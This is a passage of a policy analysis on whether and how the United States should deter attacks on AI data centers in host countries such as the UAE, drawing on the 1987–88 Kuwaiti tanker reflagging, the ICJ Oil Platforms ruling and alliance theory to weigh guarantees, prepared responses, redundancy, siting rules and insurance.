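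A U.S. promise to defend an overseas data center could turn a replaceable building into another Quemoy. Washington might feel obliged to risk a war over chips that could be replaced within weeks, when it could otherwise have treated a strike as a commercial loss and left it to the insurers and the operator. A rival that wanted to embarrass the United States would also have a new reason to choose that site. Sites without such a promise might become more tempting too, as Yijiangshan did once the U.S. defense treaty with Taiwan had left it out.

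## Could data centers be protected as Kuwaiti tankers were in 1987–88?

The United States could not protect data centers in quite the same way, because a building, unlike a ship, does not take its nationality from a flag. In 1987, the United States put its flag on 11 Kuwaiti tankers and sent warships to escort them through the Persian Gulf. Iran rarely hit those tankers, but it did test the American promise to protect them, and the United States ended up destroying much of the Iranian navy. The closest substitutes for a flag would mostly protect a data center from its host country or make it look more like a military target.

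### How the tankers became American

During the Iran–Iraq War of 1980–1988, Kuwait lent Iraq money and let it import weapons through Kuwaiti ports. Iraq attacked tankers carrying Iranian oil. Because Iraq exported its own oil by pipeline, Iran had no Iraqi tankers to attack, so it attacked ships trading with Iraq's Arab supporters instead. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee staff report *War in the Persian Gulf* (1987), 26 of the 35 vessels that Iran is known to have attacked in the first two years of this "tanker war" were sailing to or from Kuwait.

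Officials at Kuwait's state tanker company told the committee's staff that they had approached Washington and Moscow at the same time, in September 1986. The Americans replied that the ships would have to meet the usual rules. They didn't offer naval protection, and the Kuwaitis didn't ask for it, largely because they thought Iran would never dare attack ships flying the American flag. The Soviet Union had no procedure for reflagging foreign ships but offered to make an exception for 11 tankers. When Washington found out, it offered to reflag all 11 and protect them too. Kuwait accepted, and chartered three Soviet tankers for balance. Other Gulf governments thought the approach to Moscow had been a shrewd way to get the United States involved. A host country that wanted American protection for its data centers could try the same approach by seeking an offer from China.

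To become American, each tanker needed an American owner, an American captain and a Coast Guard inspection, according to Weinberger (1987) in *A Report to the Congress on Security Arrangements in the Persian Gulf*. A company counted as American if its chief executive, chairman and most of its directors were U.S. citizens, so Kuwait transferred the tankers to a new company in Delaware. The rest of the crew could be foreign if the ship stayed away from American ports. The United States could requisition the tankers in a crisis and guarantee that they carried no weapons for Iraq. "They are your vessels now, it is your responsibility to protect them," a Kuwaiti official told the Senate staff.

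Many members of Congress were uneasy, especially after an Iraqi jet mistakenly hit the frigate USS *Stark* on 17 May 1987 and killed 37 sailors. Both chambers voted to demand a report on security in the Gulf. Members also introduced bills to remove American forces and to enact a "Persian Gulf Reflagging Sunset Act" (GovInfo, *Middle East*). The main legal dispute was over the War Powers Resolution, a 1973 law that requires a president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent. Secretary of Defense Weinberger argued that the law didn't apply because the escorts would deter attacks. He thought Iran was unlikely to attack an American-flagged merchant ship openly, though he warned of attacks that nobody could trace. President Reagan rejected a bipartisan request for a delay, and the first convoy sailed on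 21–22 July.

### How Iran tested the promise

On 24 July, the tanker *Bridgeton* struck a mine while sailing in that first convoy. The huge tanker stayed afloat, but the same mine could have sunk one of its escorts, so the warships moved behind it for protection. The United States had prepared no defense against mines, and it didn't visibly retaliate. On 21 September, American helicopters caught an Iranian ship, the *Iran Ajr*, laying mines in an anchorage near Bahrain. They attacked, killing three Iranians, and American forces captured the ship and 26 survivors.

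Then, in October, three missiles hit targets in Kuwaiti waters, providing something close to a controlled test of how much difference the US flag made. The missiles were Chinese-made Silkworms, which the United States said Iran had fired from occupied Iraqi territory.

| Date (1987) | Target | Owner | Flag | American response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 October | Tanker *Sungari* | American | Liberian | None at the time |
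| 16 October | Tanker *Sea Isle City* | Kuwait, through an American company | American | Destruction of Iranian oil platforms on 19 October |
| 22 October | Kuwait's offshore oil terminal | Kuwait | None, because it was a fixed installation | Trade embargo a week later |

Richer (2024), in *No Sense in Military Terms*, dates the last attack to September, but the embargo came at the end of October, so the September date must be a mistake.

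Of the three attacks, only the one on the American-flagged ship brought a quick military response. The attack on the American-owned *Sungari* did not, which suggests that an attack on Amazon's data centers might not either. But the two ship attacks also differed in other ways. The *Sea Isle City* was the second tanker hit in two days, and its American captain was among the injured. (The U.S. Naval Institute's *Tanker War* (1988) counts 18 injured, and the International Court of Justice later counted six.) The oil terminal is the most like a data center of the three targets, since both are fixed installations on a host's territory. Iran hit it three days after the American attack on the platforms, so that attack had not deterred another strike on Kuwaiti property.

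American policy left the defense of ships in Kuwaiti waters to Kuwait, whatever flag they flew. When the *Sea Isle City* was attacked, it had finished its escorted voyage and was outside the area the US Navy had promised to protect, but Washington still retaliated. Iran could reasonably have read the policy as a limit on the American promise.

The most serious test came on 14 April 1988, when the frigate USS *Samuel B. Roberts* hit a mine after escorting a convoy. The explosion injured ten sailors and badly damaged the ship. Four days later, the United States launched Operation Praying Mantis, in which its forces wrecked two more groups of oil platforms, sank the Iranian frigate *Sahand* and a missile boat, and crippled another frigate.

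Richer argues that Iran couldn't have foreseen such a severe response. It had been laying mines for over a year, and the United States had not visibly responded when one hit the *Bridgeton*. Iran was also losing oil revenue to Iraqi air attacks and had few other ways to put pressure on Iraq's supporters. This is a fair account of Iran's motives, but it understates how much warning Iran had. By then, American forces had captured the *Iran Ajr* and destroyed platforms, and Washington told the United Nations that it had warned Iran about mines four times. Iran had good reason to expect a response, though perhaps not one on that scale.

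Mines suited Iran because it could deny laying them. In the earlier model, an attacker gained 5 from a strike on an allied site that carried a 30% chance of retaliation. Suppose a U.S. flag raised that chance to 60%, but only when the United States could identify the attacker. If it could identify the attacker half the time, the overall chance would still be 30%, and the attacker would still gain 5. Deniable sabotage or hacking could weaken a promise to defend a data center in the same way.

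The escorts also put American crews in situations where they could kill civilians by mistake. In November 1987, the crew of an American frigate mistook a fishing boat for an Iranian speedboat and fired on it, killing one man. On 3 July 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when it mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an attacking fighter jet and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Air-defense crews guarding a campus in Abu Dhabi would also have to make quick decisions near busy civilian air routes.

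Iran accepted a ceasefire with Iraq two weeks after the airliner was lost. American pressure contributed, but Richer gives more weight to eight years of exhausting war and to Iraq's recapture of territory that Iran had hoped to use in negotiations. The end of the tanker war is therefore weak evidence that the escorts deterred Iran.

### Did Iran attack other ships instead?

Attacks on shipping rose after the escorts began. The Naval Institute gives monthly counts for 1987, which work out as follows.

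| Period in 1987 | Iranian attacks per month | Iraqi attacks per month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January–June | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| July–August | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| September–December | 12.5 | 12.0 |

The summer lull was a pause in open attacks after a UN ceasefire resolution, which happened to pass just before the first convoy sailed. When the pause ended, both sides attacked more than twice as often as before. Iran mostly struck in response to Iraqi attacks, so Iraq's campaign explains the increase better than the American escorts do.

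The evidence on whether Iran switched targets is mixed. The Naval Institute reports 40 attacks on ships sailing to or from Kuwait in 1987, up from ten in 1986, and another count puts 16 of them after the escorts began. Together, these figures would mean about 3.6 attacks a month before the first convoy and 3.0 a month afterward. Since Iran was attacking more ships overall, Kuwait's share of its attacks would have fallen from roughly 70% to under 30%. Iran may have shifted toward ships that had nothing to do with Kuwait. But the figures come from different counts, and a few misclassified attacks would change them noticeably.

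Iran could still hurt Kuwait without attacking American-flagged ships. The reflagged tankers carried mostly refined products and liquefied gas, while other countries' ships carried most of Kuwait's crude oil. Three Iranian attacks on such ships in December reportedly put some of Kuwait's delivery contracts at risk. Of the 169 ships that the UN listed as attacked in 1987, only two flew the American flag, while 26 flew the Liberian flag, 22 the Cypriot and 16 the Panamanian.

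Two attacks is a small number, but there had been none in the previous three years. American warships had escorted a few American-flagged ships every month since 1983, and neither Iran nor Iraq had attacked any of them. But those ships were not Kuwaiti, and Iran had a particular reason to attack Kuwait's trade, which remained after Kuwait's tankers took the American flag.

The escorts probably made individual voyages safer. They protected 259 ships over 14 months, according to The Iran Primer's *U.S.-Iran Showdown in the Gulf*, and the *Bridgeton* appears to have been the only merchant ship damaged under escort. That is 0.4% of escorted ships, which can be roughly compared with the Naval Institute's estimate that 1–2% of ships using the Gulf came under attack, which includes Iraqi attacks on ships serving Iran. The extra military cost was $69 million for July to September 1987, according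 to GAO's *Additional Costs to Government* (1987), and $10–15 million a month after that, according to the Naval Institute.

This strategy would be less useful for data centers. A warship could protect a tanker for a few days and then escort another, but a campus needs protection all the time. If the United States guarded only Stargate UAE, a rival could strike Amazon's buildings or a Saudi site instead.

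### When is an attack on a ship an attack on its country?

In 1992, Iran sued the United States over the oil platforms. The International Court of Justice rejected the American claim of self-defense (*Case concerning Oil Platforms*, 2003). The court required the United States to prove that Iran had attacked it, that the attack was serious enough to count as an "armed attack", and that destroying the platforms was a necessary and proportionate response.

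The United States failed on the first point. It had no fragments of the missile that hit the *Sea Isle City*, and the court found its satellite images unclear. Its main witness was a Kuwaiti officer who testified ten years later that he had seen a missile pass overhead. The mines found near the *Samuel B. Roberts* had serial numbers that matched those on Iranian mines. The court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", because Iraq was also laying mines.

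The court then asked whether the incidents would have amounted to an armed attack on the United States if Iran had been responsible for all of them. It said no, even when it considered them together. In the full judgment, published by WorldCourts, three of the reasons matter for data centers:

- **Ownership:** The *Texaco Caribbean*, a tanker that hit a mine in August 1987, was American-owned but did not fly the American flag. An attack on it was therefore not in itself an attack on the United States.
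- **Aim:** A missile fired at the *Sea Isle City* from over 100 km away could only have been meant to hit some target in Kuwaiti waters, not that ship in particular. Nor was there proof that anyone had laid the *Bridgeton*'s mine for an American ship.
- **Military status:** The court did not rule out that mining a single warship could be enough to justify self-defense.

Under the court's ruling, a merchant ship must fly the American flag to count as American. The court never said that an attack on one such ship would justify war, so it may not. The ruling came 15 years after the fighting, too late to restrain anyone involved.

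The point about ownership supports the earlier conclusion that a strike on an American company's data center abroad is not in itself an attack on the United States. The point about aim helps a claim of self-defense more, because a building stays in one place and an attacker would find it harder to claim it was aiming at something else. Proving who was responsible could be as hard as it was in 1987, especially after a fire or a cyberattack.

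The court also faulted the choice of platforms as targets. The United States had complained repeatedly to Iran about mines but never about military activity on the platforms, which suggested that destroying them wasn't necessary. The court found Operation Praying Mantis disproportionate to the mining of one ship that did not sink and lost no crew. A president who answered the destruction of an empty server hall with a large bombing campaign would face the same objection. But Iran won no compensation, because the court found that the attacks had not interrupted any oil trade between the two countries.

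### What could take the place of a flag?

The United States could give a foreign data center some kind of American status in at least four ways, none of which would make the host's land American territory.

| Substitute | What would change for an attacker | What would not change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Land leased as an American base | A strike could kill American troops and would hit a military site | The host would still be sovereign, and the site would be a lawful target in a war |
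| American government tenants | Washington would lose something of its own | The building's nationality |
| Data embassy | Very little | The host's sovereignty and the attacker's ability to strike |
| Declared guarantee | Retaliation would be more likely | The building's nationality and the attacker's chance of escaping blame |

In peacetime, moving a data center onto an American base would do the most to raise the stakes of attacking it. The land would normally remain the host's. At Guantánamo Bay, for example, a 1903 agreement gives the United States "complete jurisdiction and control" but leaves Cuba with ultimate sovereignty. An attacker would care instead that it was striking American forces, which Iran reportedly decided not to do in 2019. In 2026, however, Iran attacked American bases in the Gulf almost as soon as the war began, so a data center on one of those bases would have been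 more exposed than one outside it.

The tankers' claim to protection depended on their being civilian, and their escorts could certify that they carried nothing for Iraq's army. A data center would lose that advantage if it sat on a military base or rented server space to the Pentagon. Iran has already cited Amazon's military contracts to justify attacking the company, and a publicly announced military tenant would strengthen that argument. A secret tenant would avoid this problem but couldn't deter anyone. Civilian agencies might be safer tenants, but losing some visa records would give a president little reason to fight.

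A "data embassy" protects the government that owns the data much more than the building that stores it, although it sounds like the closest match to a tanker's flag. In 2017, Estonia signed an agreement with Luxembourg to keep copies of important government databases in a data center there. Luxembourg's officials may not enter Estonia's part of the building without permission, much as they may not enter an embassy. The copies are meant to keep the Estonian state running if an attack or occupation disables the servers at home. This is deterrence by denial, because disabling those servers would achieve less. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in 2025 that would let foreign governments make similar arrangements there.

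An American data embassy in Abu Dhabi could help prevent Emirati officials from searching the servers or seizing a model, but Iran would not be a party to the agreement and could still destroy the building with a missile. Even attacks on real embassies don't reliably bring retaliation. China accepted compensation after American bombs killed three people at its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, although it doubted that the bombing was a mistake. Iran did fire over 300 drones and missiles at Israel after Israel bombed an Iranian consular building in Damascus in 2024, but the bombing had killed two Iranian generals, whose deaths probably mattered more to Tehran than the building's diplomatic status.

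A declared guarantee would come closest to what the United States did for Kuwait, because the threat of force protected the tankers more than their US registration did. It could also have a stronger legal basis. In the Oil Platforms case, the United States did not claim to be defending other countries. If the UAE asked for help after a missile strike on a data center in Abu Dhabi, the United States would not need to show that the building was American, because it would be defending the UAE.

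A narrow guarantee might widen, though. Weinberger assured Congress in June 1987 that protecting 11 ships was "not part of an open-ended unilateral American commitment" to defend neutral shipping. That October, the administration reportedly refused its commander's request to help other countries' ships under attack. In late April 1988, after Operation Praying Mantis, it announced that American warships could help friendly neutral ships that asked. A president who promised to protect one data center campus in the Gulf could expect requests from the owners of the others.

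## How would extended deterrence have to change?

Keeping frontier work out of exposed countries would protect American AI with less risk than promising to fight for data centers there. Some computing will stay abroad anyway. To protect it, the United States would probably do better to threaten limited retaliation on the host country's behalf than to treat an attack on any American-owned data center as an attack on American soil. As of early December 2026, it had not publicly adopted either approach.

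A government could combine any of the five main options.

| Option | Who proposes it | Main cost | Likely failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declared promise | Harding, for CSIS | Risk of war over private property | The president backs down |
| Prepared responses | *AI Security Priorities* | Planning, and the attacker's counter-retaliation | The attacker stays anonymous or accepts the price |
| Spare capacity and dispersal | The UAE, for its own sites | Nearly $200 million a month in lost revenue for every 100 MW left idle | The attacker wants to spread fear, not destroy computing |
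| Siting rules | Egan; Brookings is studying them | About $178 million if a 100 MW site opens three months late | Developers move research abroad unnoticed |
| Shared arrangements with hosts | Harding and Phillips-Robins and colleagues, in part | Public money and slower decisions | The host declines to blame the attacker |

### A declared promise

In March 2026, Emily Harding of CSIS proposed that Washington announce it will treat an attack on critical American companies' assets as an attack on the United States. She would leave the companies unnamed, to cover many without limiting the government's options. She argues that the United States should meet the first attack after the announcement with "decisive force".

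This promise would depend on who owns a data center, so it would probably cover Amazon's cloud regions in the UAE and Bahrain, but perhaps not Stargate UAE, whose chips probably belong to G42. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* reports that another attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai about a month after the first strikes on Amazon. Under Harding's policy, a president would have had to decide during the war whether Oracle was critical. The policy also leaves unclear whether hacking counts as an attack, and if it does, rivals would test the promise all the time.

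Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways for leaders to show that they are serious about such a promise. They can tie their hands, for example by making a public threat that would embarrass them at home if they didn't carry it out. Or they can sink costs by paying for something in advance, such as moving troops.

Suppose that retaliating for a strike would do the United States 30 units of harm and 20 units of good. Retaliating would then leave the country 10 units worse off than doing nothing, and the rival would know it. If the president had publicly promised to retaliate, and breaking that promise would bring 15 units of harm through humiliation, retaliating would become the better choice.

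Sunk costs are evidence of a government's intentions, but they don't change that later decision, because the money is gone either way. A government with no intention of fighting wouldn't spend 12 on troops to bluff if it would gain only 8 from being believed. A rival that sees a government spend 12 can therefore infer that it is serious.

In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. That result favors a firm promise like Harding's, but later work gives reasons for doubt. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilizing an army combines the two methods, since it costs money and also improves the chance of winning a war. Bluffing is possible in a model that includes both effects, so a rival couldn't treat a deployment as proof of willingness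 to fight.

Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that governments rarely tie their hands over war. They fear getting stuck in the wrong war, so they prefer sunk costs and write treaties that leave them a way out. Reiter finds flexible wording in every alliance since 1945. A real commitment to use decisive force to defend a data center would therefore bind the United States more tightly than its treaties bind it to defend Tokyo or Berlin, and a rival might reasonably doubt that any president meant it.

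Public promises to defend allies can still help deter attacks. In *Signaling Alliance Commitments*, Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014) asked whether nuclear powers can protect allies just by announcing that they will defend them, or must also station nuclear weapons on their territory. They report in a summary, *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs*, that stationing the weapons did little compared with the alliance itself. But those alliances protected whole countries, so the finding may not extend to a promise to defend data centers.

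Leaving the companies unnamed, as Harding suggests, would make the promise easier to escape. A president who wanted to avoid a fight could say that the company attacked wasn't critical. That might cut the humiliation in the example from 15 to 5, and doing nothing would again be the better choice. But publishing a list would tell a rival which companies it could hit safely.

A promise to help the host if it asked would avoid some of this. It would cover Emirati chips as well as American ones and have a firmer legal basis. It would also be a bigger commitment than any the United States has yet made to the UAE in writing.

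### Responses matched to the damage

A second option is to decide in advance roughly how the United States would respond to different kinds of attack. *AI Security Priorities* suggests that researchers start by working out what level of response would suit the theft of model weights, sabotage of infrastructure, attacks on the supply chain and coercion of AI staff. It recommends a detailed, mostly secret strategy and a short public statement that is deliberately less specific.

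A president could ignore a secret plan without embarrassment, so it wouldn't commit anyone to retaliating. It could still make retaliation more likely, because officials would have options ready.

A limited response that a rival thinks is likely can deter better than a devastating one it thinks is unlikely. In the earlier model of the attacker's choice, a strike on an allied site was worth 20 units to the attacker. If the chance of retaliation is 90%, retaliation that does just over 22 units of harm is enough to deter the strike. If the chance is 30%, the harm has to be almost 67 units. Uncertainty about who attacked limits how likely retaliation can be. If investigators can identify the attacker only half the time, retaliation has to do more than 40 units of harm, however determined the president is.

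*AI Security Priorities* notes that the American government usually works out who carried out a major cyberattack but finds it harder to prove this in public. It recommends that the strategy settle in advance how Washington would act on its own judgment if the accused government denied responsibility.

The obvious proportionate response to the destruction of a data center is to destroy one of the attacker's. That might work against China, which has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, but Iran has no known AI campus comparable to Stargate UAE. Destroying Iranian property of equal value would be dangerous. The first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi will cost $30 billion, and doing that much damage in Iran would probably mean bombing its oil industry. Iran might then carry out its threats against the Gulf states' refineries and power grids.

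A narrower response would target the forces that carried out the strike. It wouldn't require comparing the value of chips and oil terminals, and it would be easier to justify as self-defense. But it might do too little harm to deter a government that considers drones and their crews expendable. Sanctions have a similar weakness against Iran, which is already heavily sanctioned.

Publishing the planned response to each kind of attack in detail would let a rival pick the attacks that it thought were worth the consequences. *AI Security Priorities* therefore advises against a rigid public schedule of responses.

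### Spare capacity, dispersal and moving the work

A strike achieves less if the operator can quickly move its work to other data centers. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls for more data centers to provide redundancy, along with faster permits and more power generation.

Keeping chips idle for emergencies would be very expensive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100 MW data center earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. Holding a gigawatt in reserve for Stargate UAE would therefore mean giving up almost $24 billion a year in revenue, not much less than the site costs to build.

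A developer could keep a cheaper reserve by using some chips for useful work that can wait, such as experiments, and pausing that work if it lost a site abroad. This would cost very little before an attack and would delay some research after one. Smaller companies could buy the right to take over chips running someone else's low-priority work, though the seller would want to be paid for the risk.

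Spare chips would be useless unless operators also kept current copies of models and customer files outside the host country, and some host governments won't allow this for sensitive records. Estonia's arrangement with Luxembourg shows that a government can solve this problem if it wants to. The UAE's plan to spread its sites around the country would limit the damage from one strike, but Iran could still strike every site.

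Redundancy does little against an attacker whose main aim is political. Iran wanted to hurt the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest, and pictures of a burning Amazon building could do that even if every customer was back online the same day. Brookings also warns that reinforced construction and air defenses are expensive and may still fail to protect a site.

### Rules about what can be built where

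The United States could also decide that some work should never depend on a foreign site. In August 2026, Brookings researchers asked which assets and workloads can go in which countries, and under what conditions. They want to compare types of computing, the host country's laws and security forces, who owns and operates the site, and which risks contracts or diplomacy could reduce. They haven't proposed rules yet, but they planned to publish their framework and policy options over the following nine months.

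A sensible rule would probably keep large training runs, research on unreleased models and the weights of those models in the United States, and let foreign sites serve local users. Those sites need a model's weights to run it, so keeping all weights in the United States would prevent Stargate UAE from offering Emirati ministries the best models. A developer could limit foreign sites to models it has already released. It could also make theft harder by using confidential computing, which protects data inside the hardware while the chips process it. *AI Security Priorities* ranks this fourth among its most important priorities, though it would not protect a site from a missile strike.

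The United States briefly had siting rules of this kind. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which offered big American cloud companies a general authorization to export chips if they kept at least half of their AI computing in the United States and put no more than 7% in any one country outside a group of close allies. The Trump administration abandoned the framework that May. In July, the think tank that published Egan's report quoted Egan as wanting a strategy that "protects the frontier while building trusted partnerships around the world" (CNAS 2025).

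The main drawback of such rules is delay. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a three-month delay to a 100 MW American site would lose about $178 million. Companies are already short of sites at home. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* reports that Silicon Valley companies are exploring whether to move some of their computing abroad, and that Saudi Arabia and the UAE hope to attract it. A rule could also fail unnoticed if a developer gave researchers a few thousand chips at a site it had described as serving customers, so regulators would need some way to check how the chips are used.

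Moving AI work from allied countries to the United States mostly removes the danger from missiles. The Modern War Institute expects a location inside the United States to protect a data center from "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks". Moving the work does little to stop hackers, however. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) repeats official warnings that state-sponsored groups are already inside American infrastructure networks.

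### Sharing the burden with hosts

Harding's other two proposals would help companies directly. American technology firms complain that U.S. government intelligence reaches them late or in fragments, and Harding wants them to have priority access. Harding also suggests that Washington could act as a backup insurer. Neither proposal includes the host government, which would have some of the best information and would suffer most from a wider war.

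Early warning matters more for a data center than for an oil plant, because an operator with a few hours' notice can copy recent data and move customers to other sites. The host country and the United States could agree to pass warnings to operators at the same time, and agree on how to collect and share evidence after an attack. The United States would have satellites and intercepted messages, while the host would have the wreckage and its own radar records. The United States lacked that kind of physical evidence in the oil platforms case.

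Insurance is an urgent problem. Many commercial policies exclude war, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war cover in the Gulf rose nineteenfold, to $5 million for every $100 million insured. At that rate, covering the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi would cost $1.5 billion, assuming insurers would sell that much cover. If the quoted price is for a year, it is five times the premium they assume in their long-war scenario.

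A public insurer could offer coverage, but cheap coverage would encourage companies to build in dangerous places. To reduce that risk, the host could pay the first part of any loss and the United States could pay only for a disaster. The host would then have more reason to protect the site and avoid provoking its neighbors. Common standards for reporting incidents could also be part of the arrangement. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest such standards for a coalition of democracies, which wouldn't include the Gulf monarchies.

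The decision to retaliate is the hardest thing to share with a host country. A host within range of the attacker would probably suffer the next strike, so it has a fair claim to be consulted. But if it could veto a response, the attacker might frighten it into using the veto or calling the attack an accident. Washington would probably accept no more than a duty to consult, like the one in its agreement with Bahrain.

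### The case against any guarantee

Critics of alliances have long argued that promising to defend other countries draws a state into wars. *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* (Priebe, Rooney and colleagues, 2021) lists three ways this could happen. The United States may come to treat a partner's interests as its own, the partner may take more risks, or the United States may fight to protect its reputation. Defending data centers raises a further problem, because soldiers would be risking their lives for a company's property.

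Snyder (1984) argues in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* that members of an alliance fear both abandonment, meaning that their partner will fail to help them, and entrapment, meaning that it will pull them into a fight they don't want. Reducing one fear tends to increase the other. Snyder also notes that a firm, explicit commitment gives a state more influence over its adversary but less bargaining power over its ally than a weak, ambiguous one would. A clear promise to protect Emirati data centers might therefore deter Iran but make the UAE harder to restrain.

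In 2026 the Gulf hosts had reason to fear both that the United States would abandon them and that it would draw them into its wars. They complained that American protection wasn't enough, and Iran had attacked them because the United States went to war. Snyder thought the problem was milder in the Cold War, when West European governments had no real alternative to the United States. Gulf governments have more choice of partners, so Washington has to worry more about losing them.

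Beckley (2015) argues in *The Myth of Entangling Alliances* that alliances have drawn the United States into far fewer conflicts than many people assume, and blames unwise wars on American leaders rather than their allies. The American Conservative's *Entangling and Enabling Alliances* counters that Vietnam is a large exception and that allies and clients have drawn the United States into conflicts several times. Reiter agrees that President Johnson felt bound by an alliance to defend South Vietnam, but regards this as unusual. The fear of entrapment is probably exaggerated for treaties that let the United States stay out of a war. Entrapment would be a more serious risk under a promise that required the United States to use force after the first strike.

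Rubin argues in a 2026 article on alliance ethics that a state may refuse to defend an ally that is very likely to entrap it soon, if the state can't reduce that risk another way. The United States could similarly add a condition that its guarantee lapses if the host starts the war. That condition would reassure Americans, but it wouldn't have helped in 2026, when the war began with an American and Israeli attack.

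A free guarantee would also encourage companies to build in riskier places. If war insurance costs 1% of a site's price each year, government protection that made insurance unnecessary would save the owners of a $30 billion site about $300 million a year, and they would have less reason to choose a safer location such as Ohio. Washington could charge for protection or limit it to sites that followed its rules, much as it made Kuwait's tankers meet American rules before they could fly the American flag.

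A promise to defend data centers could mark them as targets. *AI Security Priorities* concedes that naming AI assets as strategically important could advertise both their value and their weakness. This is a small worry in the Gulf, where Iran has already published its own lists of targets. It matters more in Japan or Germany, where a rival may not yet think of data centers as targets.

Guarantees would strain American forces, too. A threat of punishment doesn't require soldiers at every site, but after a first attack every host would ask for air defenses, and the United States has other uses for them. It might also find the commitment hard to end. American alliances since the Second World War have lasted more than 40 years on average, according to Defense Priorities, a think tank skeptical of such commitments. Owners replace AI chips every three to six years, so a guarantee could long outlast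 the chips it was meant to protect.

### What has the United States adopted?

As of early December 2026, the United States does not appear to have published a policy for responding to an attack on AI infrastructure, though it may have made private threats or classified plans. The closest thing to one is its public promise in the executive order on Qatar, which mentions critical infrastructure but covers a state, not a company.

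Other documents call AI important but don't say what would happen to an attacker. A national security memorandum of October 2024 made it official policy to protect American AI from foreign spies, and the AI Action Plan of July 2025 declared building data centers a national security imperative. Congress has concentrated on other matters. The section on military bases in the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* is about the energy use of data centers there.

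Washington has adopted parts of the remaining options. Private companies are building huge amounts of data center capacity in the United States, mainly for commercial reasons, which provides some redundancy. The January 2025 siting limits no longer apply, and the Gulf chip deals restrict hosts' ties with China more than they restrict what American developers may run in the Gulf. The United States cooperates with hosts on air defense, and its agreement with Bahrain includes a duty to consult. But there is no known public arrangement for insuring foreign AI sites or for deciding jointly how to respond to an attack on one.

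The most developed call for a policy is in *AI Security Priorities*, which draws on interviews with experts from government, industry and civil society and a later workshop where 14 participants scored possible priorities. A national AI deterrence strategy came first in the table of the most important priorities. According to the paper, nobody in government is currently responsible for extending American deterrence policy to AI. It recommends that officials from the National Security Council, the State, Treasury, Commerce and Defense departments and the intelligence agencies agree on a strategy, after lawyers identify which responses would need new legislation.

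The proposal is mainly about theft and sabotage of American AI in general. It barely touches on sites abroad, and it leaves open whether an attack on OpenAI's computing in Abu Dhabi should bring the same response as an attack on Abilene. A strategy that protected only the sites at home would make the difference between domestic and foreign sites clearer to a rival.

Iran has continued to make threats. In October, the state broadcaster Press TV reported a warning that further American attacks could endanger data centers, AI facilities and undersea cables across West Asia (*Inside America’s $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia*, 2026).
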